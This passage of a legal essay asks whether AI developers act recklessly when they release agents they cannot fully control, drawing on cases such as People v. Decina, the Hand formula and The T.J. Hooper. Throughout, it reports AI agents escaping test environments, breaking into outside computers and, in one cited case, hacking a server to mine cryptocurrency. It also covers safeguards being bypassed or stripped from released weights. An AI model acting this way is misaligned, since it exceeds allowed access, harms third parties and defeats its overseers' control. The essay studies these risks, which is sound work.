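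Lawmakers could also protect developers that disclose problems. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally does not use a report to punish the pilot unless it involves a crime or an accident. American courts usually refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof that the defendant was at fault. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report to prove recklessness about that incident, but it should not cover what the developer does next. Otherwise a company could publish an alarming test result, release the model anyway and claim protection because it had disclosed the result.

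The remaining option is to treat obvious risks as known, as many civil courts do, so that a developer gains nothing by failing to notice them. Each time a developer publishes a risk, the danger then becomes more obvious to the whole industry, and a careless rival finds it harder to plead ignorance. Something similar happened in the New York asbestos case *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, where the evidence included warnings about asbestos dust that trade associations had published from the 1930s onwards. Executives and employees of Crane, a valve manufacturer, belonged to some of those associations. Crane admitted that its executives knew of the danger by the early 1970s, but it gave no warnings about the dust until at least 1980.

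AI developers have had much less time, but the warnings are more direct. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, would soon be as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. A developer that releases a comparable agent in 2027 without checking whether it escapes its test environment will struggle to persuade a civil jury that the risk was not obvious. In a criminal court it could still argue that nobody at the company had thought about the risk, though the prosecutor would try to show that someone in charge had read about it in the news.

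## What it means to release a system one cannot control

Premise 2 is that the developer cannot reliably control its system. Critics use "lack of control" for at least four different problems, and a developer can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of lack of control

A system may act against its developer's intentions, as the agent in the invented example does when it breaks into outside computers. Krook gives a real case from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose agent hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had asked it to and the task did not require it.

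Users may also get a system to do harm despite its safeguards, for example by asking a chatbot to play a robber in a story and explain the robbery. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can rule this out for a general-purpose model, just as nobody can build a computer that can't send a blackmail threat. But developers do choose how far an agent follows its user. An agent that copies its user's attitude to risk would gamble on behalf of a reckless user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) contrasts such agents with agents whose attitude to risk the developer fixes or limits.

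The developer may be unable to predict or explain what the system does. Rane writes in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, even its makers are unlikely to know exactly what went wrong. Rane adds that developers, unlike consumers, know to expect surprises. As the invented example showed, a developer may still be able to forecast the total number of failures. Unpredictability is more serious if the developer cannot put a limit on the worst thing the system might do.

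Finally, the developer may be unable to withdraw the system after release. This depends almost entirely on how it released the model:

| Problem | Hosted model | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Acts against the developer's intentions | Possible, but the developer can monitor runs and stop them | Possible, and the developer usually cannot see it |
| Users turn it to harm | Possible, but the developer can tighten filters and close accounts | Possible, and users can remove the safeguards |
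| Developer cannot predict or explain it | Applies | Applies |
| Developer cannot withdraw it | Does not apply, unless somebody steals or leaks the weights | Applies |

Developers' admissions about control often concern systems that do not exist yet. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Hubinger's statement is alarming, but a company could truthfully make it and still have good control over the model it is releasing now, so supporting Premise 2 requires evidence about that model.

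### The decision to set the system going

Lack of control is normally an excuse, as when a driver has a first, unexpected heart attack at the wheel. Krook explains that the philosopher Andreas Matthias applied similar reasoning to learning machines in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap". Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept the gap. Critics of AI developers instead treat the lack of control as a reason to blame the developer.

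*People v. Decina* (1956) shows how lack of control can be a reason for blame. On 14 March 1955, Emil Decina was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when he had an epileptic seizure. His car mounted the pavement and hit a group of schoolgirls, killing four. He had lost consciousness in four or five seizures in 1954 and was taking daily medication to prevent them. A prosecutor charged him with causing the deaths by culpably negligent driving.

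Although Decina could not have steered the car during the seizure, New York's highest court, whose opinion appears in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*, looked at his earlier decision to drive. He knew that a seizure might strike at any time and that a car without a driver in control is extremely dangerous, and he "deliberately took a chance". The court added that a sudden attack without warning would be a different matter. It allowed the charge by four votes to three, but Decina got a new trial because the jury that convicted him had heard what he told a hospital doctor in confidence.

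Similar facts can also satisfy the modern test for recklessness, which differs slightly from culpable negligence. In 2015, a Bronx driver with epilepsy missed his medication, had a seizure and killed three pedestrians. He had been treated for a seizure after an earlier crash in 2011. Barrett (2017), the judge in *People v Unger*, held that this was enough evidence for a grand jury to charge him with recklessly causing the deaths, but did not decide whether he was guilty.

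The danger on any one trip may have been small. Suppose a driver has five seizures a year, spread evenly over day and night, and drives for an hour. The chance that a seizure begins during the drive is

5 / (365 × 24) ≈ 0.00057,

or about 6 in 10,000. That is close to the invented agent's 5 break-ins in 10,000 runs. The sum ignores Decina's medication, and the court made no such calculation. Still, it suggests that someone can be at fault for starting a machine that will almost certainly behave properly this time.

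Judge Charles Desmond dissented. He argued that a person cannot drive recklessly while unconscious, so the offence must be getting into the car at all. Anyone prone to blackouts would then commit a crime on every trip, even if nobody was hurt, and so might people with diabetes or those prone to sneezing fits. He thought the licensing system should decide who may drive.

His objection applies to AI as well. Every capable model has some rate of harmful behaviour, so if starting an imperfectly controlled system were always reckless, every release would be reckless. The majority answered the point about licences by saying that a licence does not relieve drivers of their own responsibility. Similarly, an AI developer with a regulator's permission could still be reckless if it used that permission after learning of a new danger.

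A question in the casebook is what would change if Decina had worn a patch that eliminates seizures in 99 of 100 people. He would then have a good argument that he had dealt with the risk, especially after a year without seizures. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous runs is less reassuring, because the patch probably works completely for any one driver, while the filter is certain to let some dangerous runs through if the model makes millions of them.

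### Autonomous weapons

Military lawyers face a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The clearest case of recklessness is a commander who sends a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians into a crowded city. He knows that it is likely to kill civilians, even though he does not know whom it will kill.

It is less clear that he has committed a war crime. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as a sufficient mental state for the crime of unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes if the people involved had neither intent nor knowledge. According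 to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), even recklessness is difficult to prove when a weapon behaves unpredictably. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, found that scholars disagree about whether this leaves a gap in accountability and whether such a gap would matter.

Much of the difficulty comes from asking whether the commander foresaw a particular attack. He may instead have known that the weapon was unreliable in those surroundings, which is easier to prove if he had seen test results. *Decina* supports focusing on knowledge of the general risk, since the driver did not have to foresee when the seizure would come or whom the car would hit.

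In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates", so that commanders, developers and others in the chain of decisions could be criminally liable for what the systems do. They would also extend accessory liability to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. However, a commander is normally responsible only for subordinates under his effective control. That doctrine could fit a developer that hosts an agent and can stop it, but it fits badly once the developer has published the weights. Accessory liability would fit better there because it concerns the decision to rely on the system.

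Bo points out that people exercise control at many stages of a weapon's life, including when programmers design it, so someone with no control during an attack may have had plenty a year earlier. *Meaningful human command* (2023) starts from a similar principle, that "humans must be accountable for who and what they deploy". Existing rules also apply before a weapon is used. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the duty to review each new weapon for legality before using it, and a US policy that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

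This scholarship supports looking for recklessness in the decision to deploy, but it does not settle how much unpredictability is too much for an agent that books flights or writes software. A commander chooses to use lethal force, so an error is likely to kill someone, whereas most errors by a commercial agent will not be fatal.

### Recalling agents like cars

Marcus made his comparison with defective brakes on 10 October 2026, after a New York Times report about Anthropic's agents. He wanted the US government to recall open-ended agents with internet access until developers can fix them. He also quoted David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI and thought the industry's internal controls fell far short of what people expect of a nuclear power plant. Robinson added, "I'm not a scientist. I'm a writer", but he had seen how OpenAI did its safety work.

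The comparison with brakes partly holds. A regulator can order a recall without knowing which car will crash, even if most cars never show the fault. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a car part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use, including failures from foreseeable abuse by owners. By that standard, the invented agent's break-ins could count as a defect, and so could some predictable misuse by customers.

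But a carmaker knows what working brakes look like and can fit them. No developer has shown that it can build a capable agent that never misbehaves, so "until they can be fixed" could mean a few weeks for a faulty filter or many years for the underlying problem. If Marcus means the latter, he is proposing a ban while research continues, which may be justified, but he would have to argue for it as a ban.

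Brake failure on the road is also dangerous almost every time, whereas agent incidents vary a great deal. In September, Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, drew attention to an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm, and reasonably asked about the others. A regulator would also need to know about those, because the total includes both attempts to access a blocked web page and the theft of data.

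A recall might also leave the source of the danger in place. The worst known break-ins happened in the companies' own tests, so withdrawing the products would not have prevented them. Robinson's criticism of internal controls is also a reason to regulate what happens inside the companies. Marcus needs evidence that the released agents, with their filters on, have the same defect to a dangerous degree.

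A hosted agent is much easier to recall than a car because the developer does not have to find the owners or wait for them to visit a garage. The developer can also remove one function, such as internet access, and leave the rest of the service running. An agent without internet access can still edit a document, whereas a car without brakes has to stay off the road until it is repaired.

### How much control is enough

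People use many things they do not fully control. Doctors do not completely understand how general anaesthetics work and cannot always predict who will react badly. New drivers make mistakes that their instructors cannot prevent. People accept these risks partly because there are measures to limit them. Drug companies run trials before doctors prescribe a medicine, and anaesthetists monitor each patient. Learners drive with a supervisor, and many places restrict new drivers at night or with passengers.

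A dog owner's liability for an attack can depend partly on what the owner knew. In 2001, two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Their keeper, Marjorie Knoller, had taken at least one of them out without a muzzle, although witnesses described about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or other animals or been out of control. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that the charge required conscious disregard of a danger to human life, and a trial judge reinstated the conviction the following year. Knoller was guilty because she had ample warning about these dogs and was not strong enough to hold them, not merely because she lacked full control, which no dog owner has.

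Incomplete control is not enough to make a release reckless. Critics have to show that the developer knew the remaining danger was serious and released the system without adequate limits on it.

The proposals rarely specify what those limits should be. The San Francisco plaintiffs complain that AI systems do not consistently act as intended, but if that were taken literally as a standard, no general-purpose model could meet it. Florida wants independent safety guardrails. Marcus told Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, that self-regulation is insufficient. His proposal in PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* is more workable: industry standards that change over time, as in finance, where a firm that does not follow best practices is in violation.

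According to Rane, a developer could provide evidence by publishing a full account of how the model behaves and letting independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. A court could also ask whether a person can override the system. But Scharf and Bazzy warn that people tend to accept a machine's recommendations uncritically, especially under time pressure. The ability to override a system is therefore weak evidence of control if the person has only two seconds to act.

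None of these proposals sets a maximum failure rate. Suppose a regulator told the developer in the invented example to show that its agent would cause no more than one break-in a day. At 2 million runs a day, the permitted rate p is 1 in 2 million. If the developer makes n independent test runs and sees no break-ins, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below p when

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p = 6 million.

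The developer would need about 6 million test runs, equal to three days of its expected traffic, without a break-in. A large company could perhaps afford that. But the result would mean little if the agent behaved better in tests than in real use, and it would not cover untested kinds of harm.

A developer can also show control by limiting the damage. It could restrict the agent to approved websites, withhold passwords and payment details, and start with a few thousand customers. It should also measure how quickly it can stop the agent. If break-ins occur at 1,000 a day and the developer needs two hours to notice a problem and shut the service down, about 83 will happen in the meantime. Cutting the delay to six minutes would lower that number to about four. These measures don't require an explanation of the model's reasoning, so they can work even while alignment research is incomplete.

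### Three hard cases

A developer can lose control of a system without releasing it, for example if an agent escapes from an internal test and breaks into another company's computers. In 2023, Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only does harm when somebody uses it. The 2026 escapes are strong evidence against treating development as safe. Howard could reply that a model is in use once a developer connects it to tools, even in a test. That fits his definition, but developers now train and test agents by letting them act, so much of the dangerous use happens before release.

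*Decina* helps distinguish innocent escapes from blameworthy ones. If the developer had good reason to think the test environment was sealed, a first escape is like a seizure without warning. If agents had already escaped, running the test again without fixing the cause is more like driving after several seizures.

A bar on release would not address either problem. It could make matters worse if the developer kept its most capable models for internal use, where the public and regulators see less of what the models do. Internal use usually involves fewer runs, which staff can watch more closely, but the model may be newer and have its safeguards off. Release adds millions of runs and customers with their own purposes, though the filters are normally on. A developer may control a model well in one setting and badly in the other, so evidence about one setting does not automatically apply to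 the other.

In the second case, a criminal misuses a hosted model. Krook recounts that in November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had bypassed Claude's safeguards and used Claude to attack about thirty targets, succeeding in a few. He compares the developer to a passenger in a 1907 English case who had the power to stop the driver's offence. He thinks a developer is not in the passenger seat when a user writes a prompt, so it would be hard to convict the developer for failing to intervene.

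That may understate how much control a host has. It runs every request on its own machines and can refuse a request or close an account. But it serves millions of users at once and must rely on software to monitor most of them. A few successful attacks by skilled hackers do not show that a developer that hosts its own system was reckless. The case against it would be much stronger if its safeguards failed against ordinary requests. Krook cites tests by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as people planning violence. Eight of ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. A developer that received such a result and changed nothing would have little reason to blame later failures on the skill of its users.

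The third developer publishes a model's weights with safeguards, and somebody else removes them. Of the three developers, this one has the most favourable precedent. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not responsible when a customer destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". In 1998 the same court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard.

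Those cases concerned compensation, and courts elsewhere are often less generous to manufacturers when a modification was foreseeable. The scale also differs, because the factory altered a machine on its own premises, whereas one person can strip the safeguards from a model and share the result with everyone. Because the developer cannot reverse publication, it has to consider beforehand what the model could do without its safeguards. A developer that tests only the protected version, knowing that users can easily remove the protection, has not measured the risk of the model that criminals will use.

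## When taking a known risk is unjustifiable

A developer can know that its system is dangerous, lack full control over it, and still be justified in releasing it, just as a surgeon can be justified in attempting an operation that may kill the patient. Premise 3 is that AI developers have no such justification. American courts often decide whether a risk was justified by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented.

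### The Hand formula

In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had gone ashore the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping an attendant on board, B, with the probability of a breakaway, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. The owner was negligent if

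B < P × L.

Hand applied the formula without figures, reasoning that barges could easily break loose in a crowded wartime harbour and that the owner should have had somebody aboard during the working day.

Suppose an unattended barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose and doing $100,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000, so the owner is negligent for refusing to pay an attendant $600 but not for refusing to pay $1,500. If the attendant would catch only half of the breakaways, he prevents an expected loss of $500, and refusing to pay $600 is no longer negligent. The test therefore compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it would remove, which may be much less than the total risk.

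Jurors rarely do this calculation. A judge normally tells them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, and lawyers use the formula to argue about what that would have been.

### Ninety days in the invented example

The developer in the invented example could build a filter within 90 days that stops the break-ins. It can release the agent now and install the filter later, or hold the agent back until the filter is ready. Waiting would cost the developer and its users $300 million in lost sales and lost use of the agent. It would also prevent 1,000 break-ins a day, each of which does $2,000 of damage on average:

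1,000 × 90 × $2,000 = $180 million.

Waiting would cost the developer and its customers $300 million and save strangers $180 million. Under the Hand formula, the developer is therefore not negligent if it releases the agent now, even though it expects 90,000 break-ins. The formula adds up gains and losses without regard to who bears them.

Now suppose that releasing the agent today also carries a probability p of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that waiting would remove this danger too. The developer should wait if

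$180 million + p × $1 trillion > $300 million,

which means that p must exceed 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300.

Nobody can measure a probability like that. No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so there is no past frequency to go by. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance is below 1 in 8,300, the developer would need about 25,000 comparable releases without a catastrophe. It has to rely on judgement, and two well-informed employees could easily differ by a factor of a hundred:

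| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss that waiting prevents | Multiple of the $300 million burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $190 million | 0.6 |
| 1 in 8,300 | $300 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.18 billion | 3.9 |
| 1 in 100 | $10.18 billion | 34 |

Spreading Amodei's 25% estimate evenly over 200 releases gives a risk of 1 in 700 per release, which is well above the threshold, but the even spread is only an assumption.

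The size of the loss is also a guess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the catastrophe cost $300 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 2,500. If it killed a million people, and the developer valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport regulators use, the threshold would be about 1 in 108,000. If 90 days of work removed only a tenth of the risk of the $1 trillion loss, the threshold would be 1 in 830.

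Human extinction does not fit the formula well. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance of it above zero justifies a 90-day delay, and the same reasoning justifies another delay when that one ends. Critics who rely on extinction therefore have to show that a particular delay would make extinction less likely.

Some precautions are justified even when p is unknown. Suppose limiting the initial release to a few thousand customers would cost the developer $20 million and halve the risk of catastrophe. Even if this prevented no break-ins, it would be worth doing whenever p exceeds 1 in 25,000. Both 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000 exceed that threshold, so a developer that cannot decide between them should still limit the release, though it can reasonably argue about the 90 days.

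### Why recklessness needs a wider gap

Under the Hand formula, a release is negligent if waiting would cost even one dollar less than the expected loss it would prevent, so it is negligent to release a model when waiting would cost $300 million and prevent an expected loss of $301 million. The Restatement (Third) test of indifference requires a much wider gap, because a conscientious manager can get a close decision wrong, but a manager who refuses a trivial expense to avoid a huge danger probably does not care about the danger.

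Courts have not fixed how large the gap must be. For illustration, suppose a jury would infer indifference only if the expected loss were ten times the burden. The chance of catastrophe would then have to exceed

($3 billion − $180 million) / $1 trillion = 0.00282,

or about 1 in 355. Anywhere between 1 in 8,300 and 1 in 355, releasing the agent would be negligent but not reckless.

This test is hard to meet because the burden is $300 million. For the $20 million limited release, the same tenfold margin gives a threshold of 1 in 2,500. A plaintiff who alleges recklessness should therefore look for a cheap precaution that the developer skipped, like the $15 improvements to the Ford Pinto, before arguing that it should have waited. The developer's wealth does not affect the calculation, because the Restatement compares the burden with the risk. But jurors may not see $300 million as a serious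 burden for a company worth hundreds of billions.

The developer also takes a legal risk if it writes the calculation down. In an experiment that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors punished companies more heavily if the companies had weighed the cost of safety against lives. Jurors may see this weighing as a cold decision to let people die. Yet a company that weighed the danger and reached a defensible answer is less indifferent than one that never considered it.

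### The benefits of AI

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement that asked for limits on AI and defended building more of it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that AI is already speeding up science, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening cyber defence. They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In September, Amodei had made the medical case by describing his father's death from a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

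If he is right, delay causes deaths, and those deaths belong on the burden side of the formula. Some of those who die may be people who would never have used the product. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to other liability rules partly because it better accounts for benefits to people outside the transaction. In the invented example, the $300 million includes only costs to the developer and its users. If three months without the agent also cost the rest of society $200 million, the developer would have to wait only if p exceeded about 1 in 3,100.

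Whether releasing an agent with a known risk is justified depends on the benefits of releasing that agent now, not the benefits of AI in general. A 90-day wait only postpones the benefits. If most customers would use the agent to book travel and tidy spreadsheets, the prospect of curing cancer has little bearing on the decision. If the value lies mainly in medical research, the developer can give laboratories supervised access and withhold the agent from everybody else, which keeps much of the benefit and reduces how often the agent runs.

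*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. On their view, then, a large enough danger to human control outweighs everything superintelligence could offer. They propose that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, but they leave open where the first threshold lies.

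### Rivals would release anyway

Amodei argued in September that authoritarian powers may end up with AI if careful companies do not build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt or pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". Commenting on the September essay in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) cites an earlier Anthropic statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

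Waiting prevents less harm when customers can switch to a rival. Suppose 70% of the invented agent's runs would move to a competitor whose agent fails just as often. Waiting would then prevent only 300 break-ins a day, or $54 million of damage over 90 days. But the burden of waiting also falls, because those customers still have an agent to use and much of the income that the developer loses goes to the competitor. A developer that counts the competitor's break-ins must therefore count the competitor's sales as well.

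Courts often refuse to excuse harm on the ground that someone else would have caused it. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the plaintiff's property. Minnesota's highest court held that the railway could be liable even if the other fire would have done the damage on its own. An AI developer has a weaker excuse than the railway, since its rival's release may never happen. If every developer could excuse its own release by pointing to its rivals, none would have to justify the danger they create together.

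Criminal law has a defence for people who choose the lesser of two evils. Under the Model Penal Code, however, a person who was reckless in bringing about the situation cannot use that defence against a charge of recklessness. In the Tech Policy Press essay *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames the danger on a handful of unregulated companies racing for market share and investors' money. Under the Code's rule, a company that joined that race late and against its will could claim the defence more easily than one that drove it.

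The argument about authoritarian states also supports building a model more than releasing it. A government can use a powerful model for defence while the public waits for a better filter. Release does bring in the money that pays for the next model. But Amodei himself estimates, in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if 90 days without sales delayed progress by 90 days, the leading company would usually still be ahead of China, though it might fall behind an American rival.

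Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei's apparent view that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research first and then negotiate. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have research resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Even these critics accept that competition from rivals can justify continuing once the alternatives have run out, but they do not think the developers have tried those alternatives.

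### An agreement to slow down

Developers could end much of the domestic race by agreeing to wait together, but competition law makes that risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that four subscribers to AI services filed in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying users across the United States. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They say slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

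Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

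The AI plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and public statements supporting an essay may not amount to one.

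The case gives a developer little excuse for releasing its own system, whatever the outcome. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that decides alone to wait 90 days has made no such agreement. The threat of a lawsuit is a reason for a legislature to impose a common delay, because the companies may not be free to agree on one themselves.

### The careful developer at the frontier

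Anthropic's main justification is that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". The company develops safety methods that others can copy, publishes its risk analyses and attracts recruits who care about safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He thinks this makes the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without Anthropic.

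Anthropic's announcement on 30 November is some evidence of care. The company has postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He described six weeks as substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may explain the rise, but the delay evidently did not frighten investors.

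Karpf doubts that a company can keep following its conscience when doing so conflicts with its interests. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf pointed out that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with the sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks, because the government can impose serious penalties on a bank that ignores its supervisors.

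*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a newsletter article (Mowshowitz, 2026), objects more directly that a leading company that improves its rivals' safety practices also pushes them to build faster. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards far too low for this to be a good trade, and notes Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent even when a company is not in the lead. Amodei acknowledges the tension and thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

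Even if he is right about the company, that does not justify each of its releases. A hospital may save more lives than any other in the city and still be liable for an operation it should have postponed. The law compares the developer with a reasonable one, so being safer than the worst competitor may not be enough.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). A plaintiff could argue that the company has named the precaution it considers necessary and taken less than a quarter of it. The company could fairly answer that waiting is a greater burden when its rivals do not wait too.

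### Industry custom

Testing and releasing models as every other leading company does may not protect a developer from liability. Judge Hand rejected a defense based on common practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), before he wrote his formula. In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio that could receive the weather forecasts. Other tugs heard the warnings and took shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Hand held the owner liable. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts must decide in the end what care requires.

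*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), by Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, applies this case to frontier AI. Courts consider reasonable practice as well as common practice, so they could give weight to a voluntary standard such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A developer that ignores such a standard could be negligent even if its competitors ignore it too.

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 and Anthropic postponed training in November, so both may find it hard to argue to a jury that no serious competitor could stop for a few weeks. But they acted at different stages and for different reasons, and neither decision amounts to a recognised standard for releases.

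*The T.J. Hooper* gives critics limited support, for two reasons. A radio was cheap and plainly worked, so the case supports a claim about a missing filter better than one about a $300 million delay. The case also concerned negligence, and custom matters more in a recklessness case, because a company that does what all careful companies do seems mistaken rather than indifferent. The Florida court in *Tesla v. Banner* relied partly on industry standards when it refused to allow punitive damages. A court has less reason to trust industry standards, though, if they come from companies that all say they are moving too fast.

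### Governments have been asked to act

The developers can also point out that they have repeatedly asked for rules. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, called for national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with the same access as employees. It would also set limits on speed and let the government block training or release. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

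A request to the government reduces the danger only if the government acts on it. Until then the developer has the same choices as before, which was the point of Landymore's joke that Altman's worry about the speed of AI needed somebody who could do something about it. Amodei wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability. By that principle, asking for legislation cannot excuse a company either.

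The request may still affect a finding of recklessness, since it is evidence that the company was concerned about the risk as well as aware of it. A jury would probably look at what the company did while it waited for an answer. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, suspects a selfish motive and calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. But a precaution that hurts competitors may still be a good one, so the motive does not show whether the plan would work.

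### Consent and the number of people exposed

Under the Hand formula, a 1-in-8,300 chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of about $120 million. Clatterbuck and colleagues use two bets to show why this is controversial. One coin toss wins 10 or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both are worth 4.5 on average, but most people would not find them equally attractive. Some people give extra weight to the worst outcome, some dislike gambling when nobody knows the odds, and others ignore very small chances. The first two attitudes favour waiting, and the third favours release. A developer may risk its own money as it likes, but it needs a better reason than its own taste for risk when others would bear the losses.

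A surgeon's patient agrees to the operation and stands to gain from it. An AI company's customers have at least accepted its terms, but a hospital hasn't agreed to anything when someone else's AI agent breaks into its systems. The law cannot require consent from everyone at risk, because then nobody could drive. George Fletcher, a legal scholar, suggested in 1972 that fairness depends on whether people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers roughly do. The hospital poses no comparable danger to the developer, so on Fletcher's view the developer owes it more than one driver owes another.

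A legislature can give a kind of consent on everyone's behalf. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology. Until society makes these decisions, the companies are making them for everyone. Lack of consent weakens any defence that relies on benefits to people other than those at risk, though it does not by itself make a release reckless in law.

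The size of the loss, L, already includes the number of people exposed. A 1-in-8,300 chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected toll, about 120 deaths, as a product that is certain to kill 120. There are still good reasons to treat the disaster as worse. A manufacturer can notice the first few deaths, recall the product, and compensate 120 families. In a single catastrophe, there would be no early deaths to prompt a recall, and the developer would be unable to compensate all the victims. Dutch guidance on hazardous plants reflects this concern. Under it, an accident that could kill ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely. American juries have no such rule for weighing larger accidents, so two juries could accept the same estimate of the probability and disagree about whether the release was justified.

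## Recklessness compared with negligence and strict liability

Critics who call a developer reckless are accusing it of something worse than carelessness. Two American bills would protect developers by making recklessness the minimum for liability in certain cases. A developer that was merely careless would owe its victims nothing in those cases.

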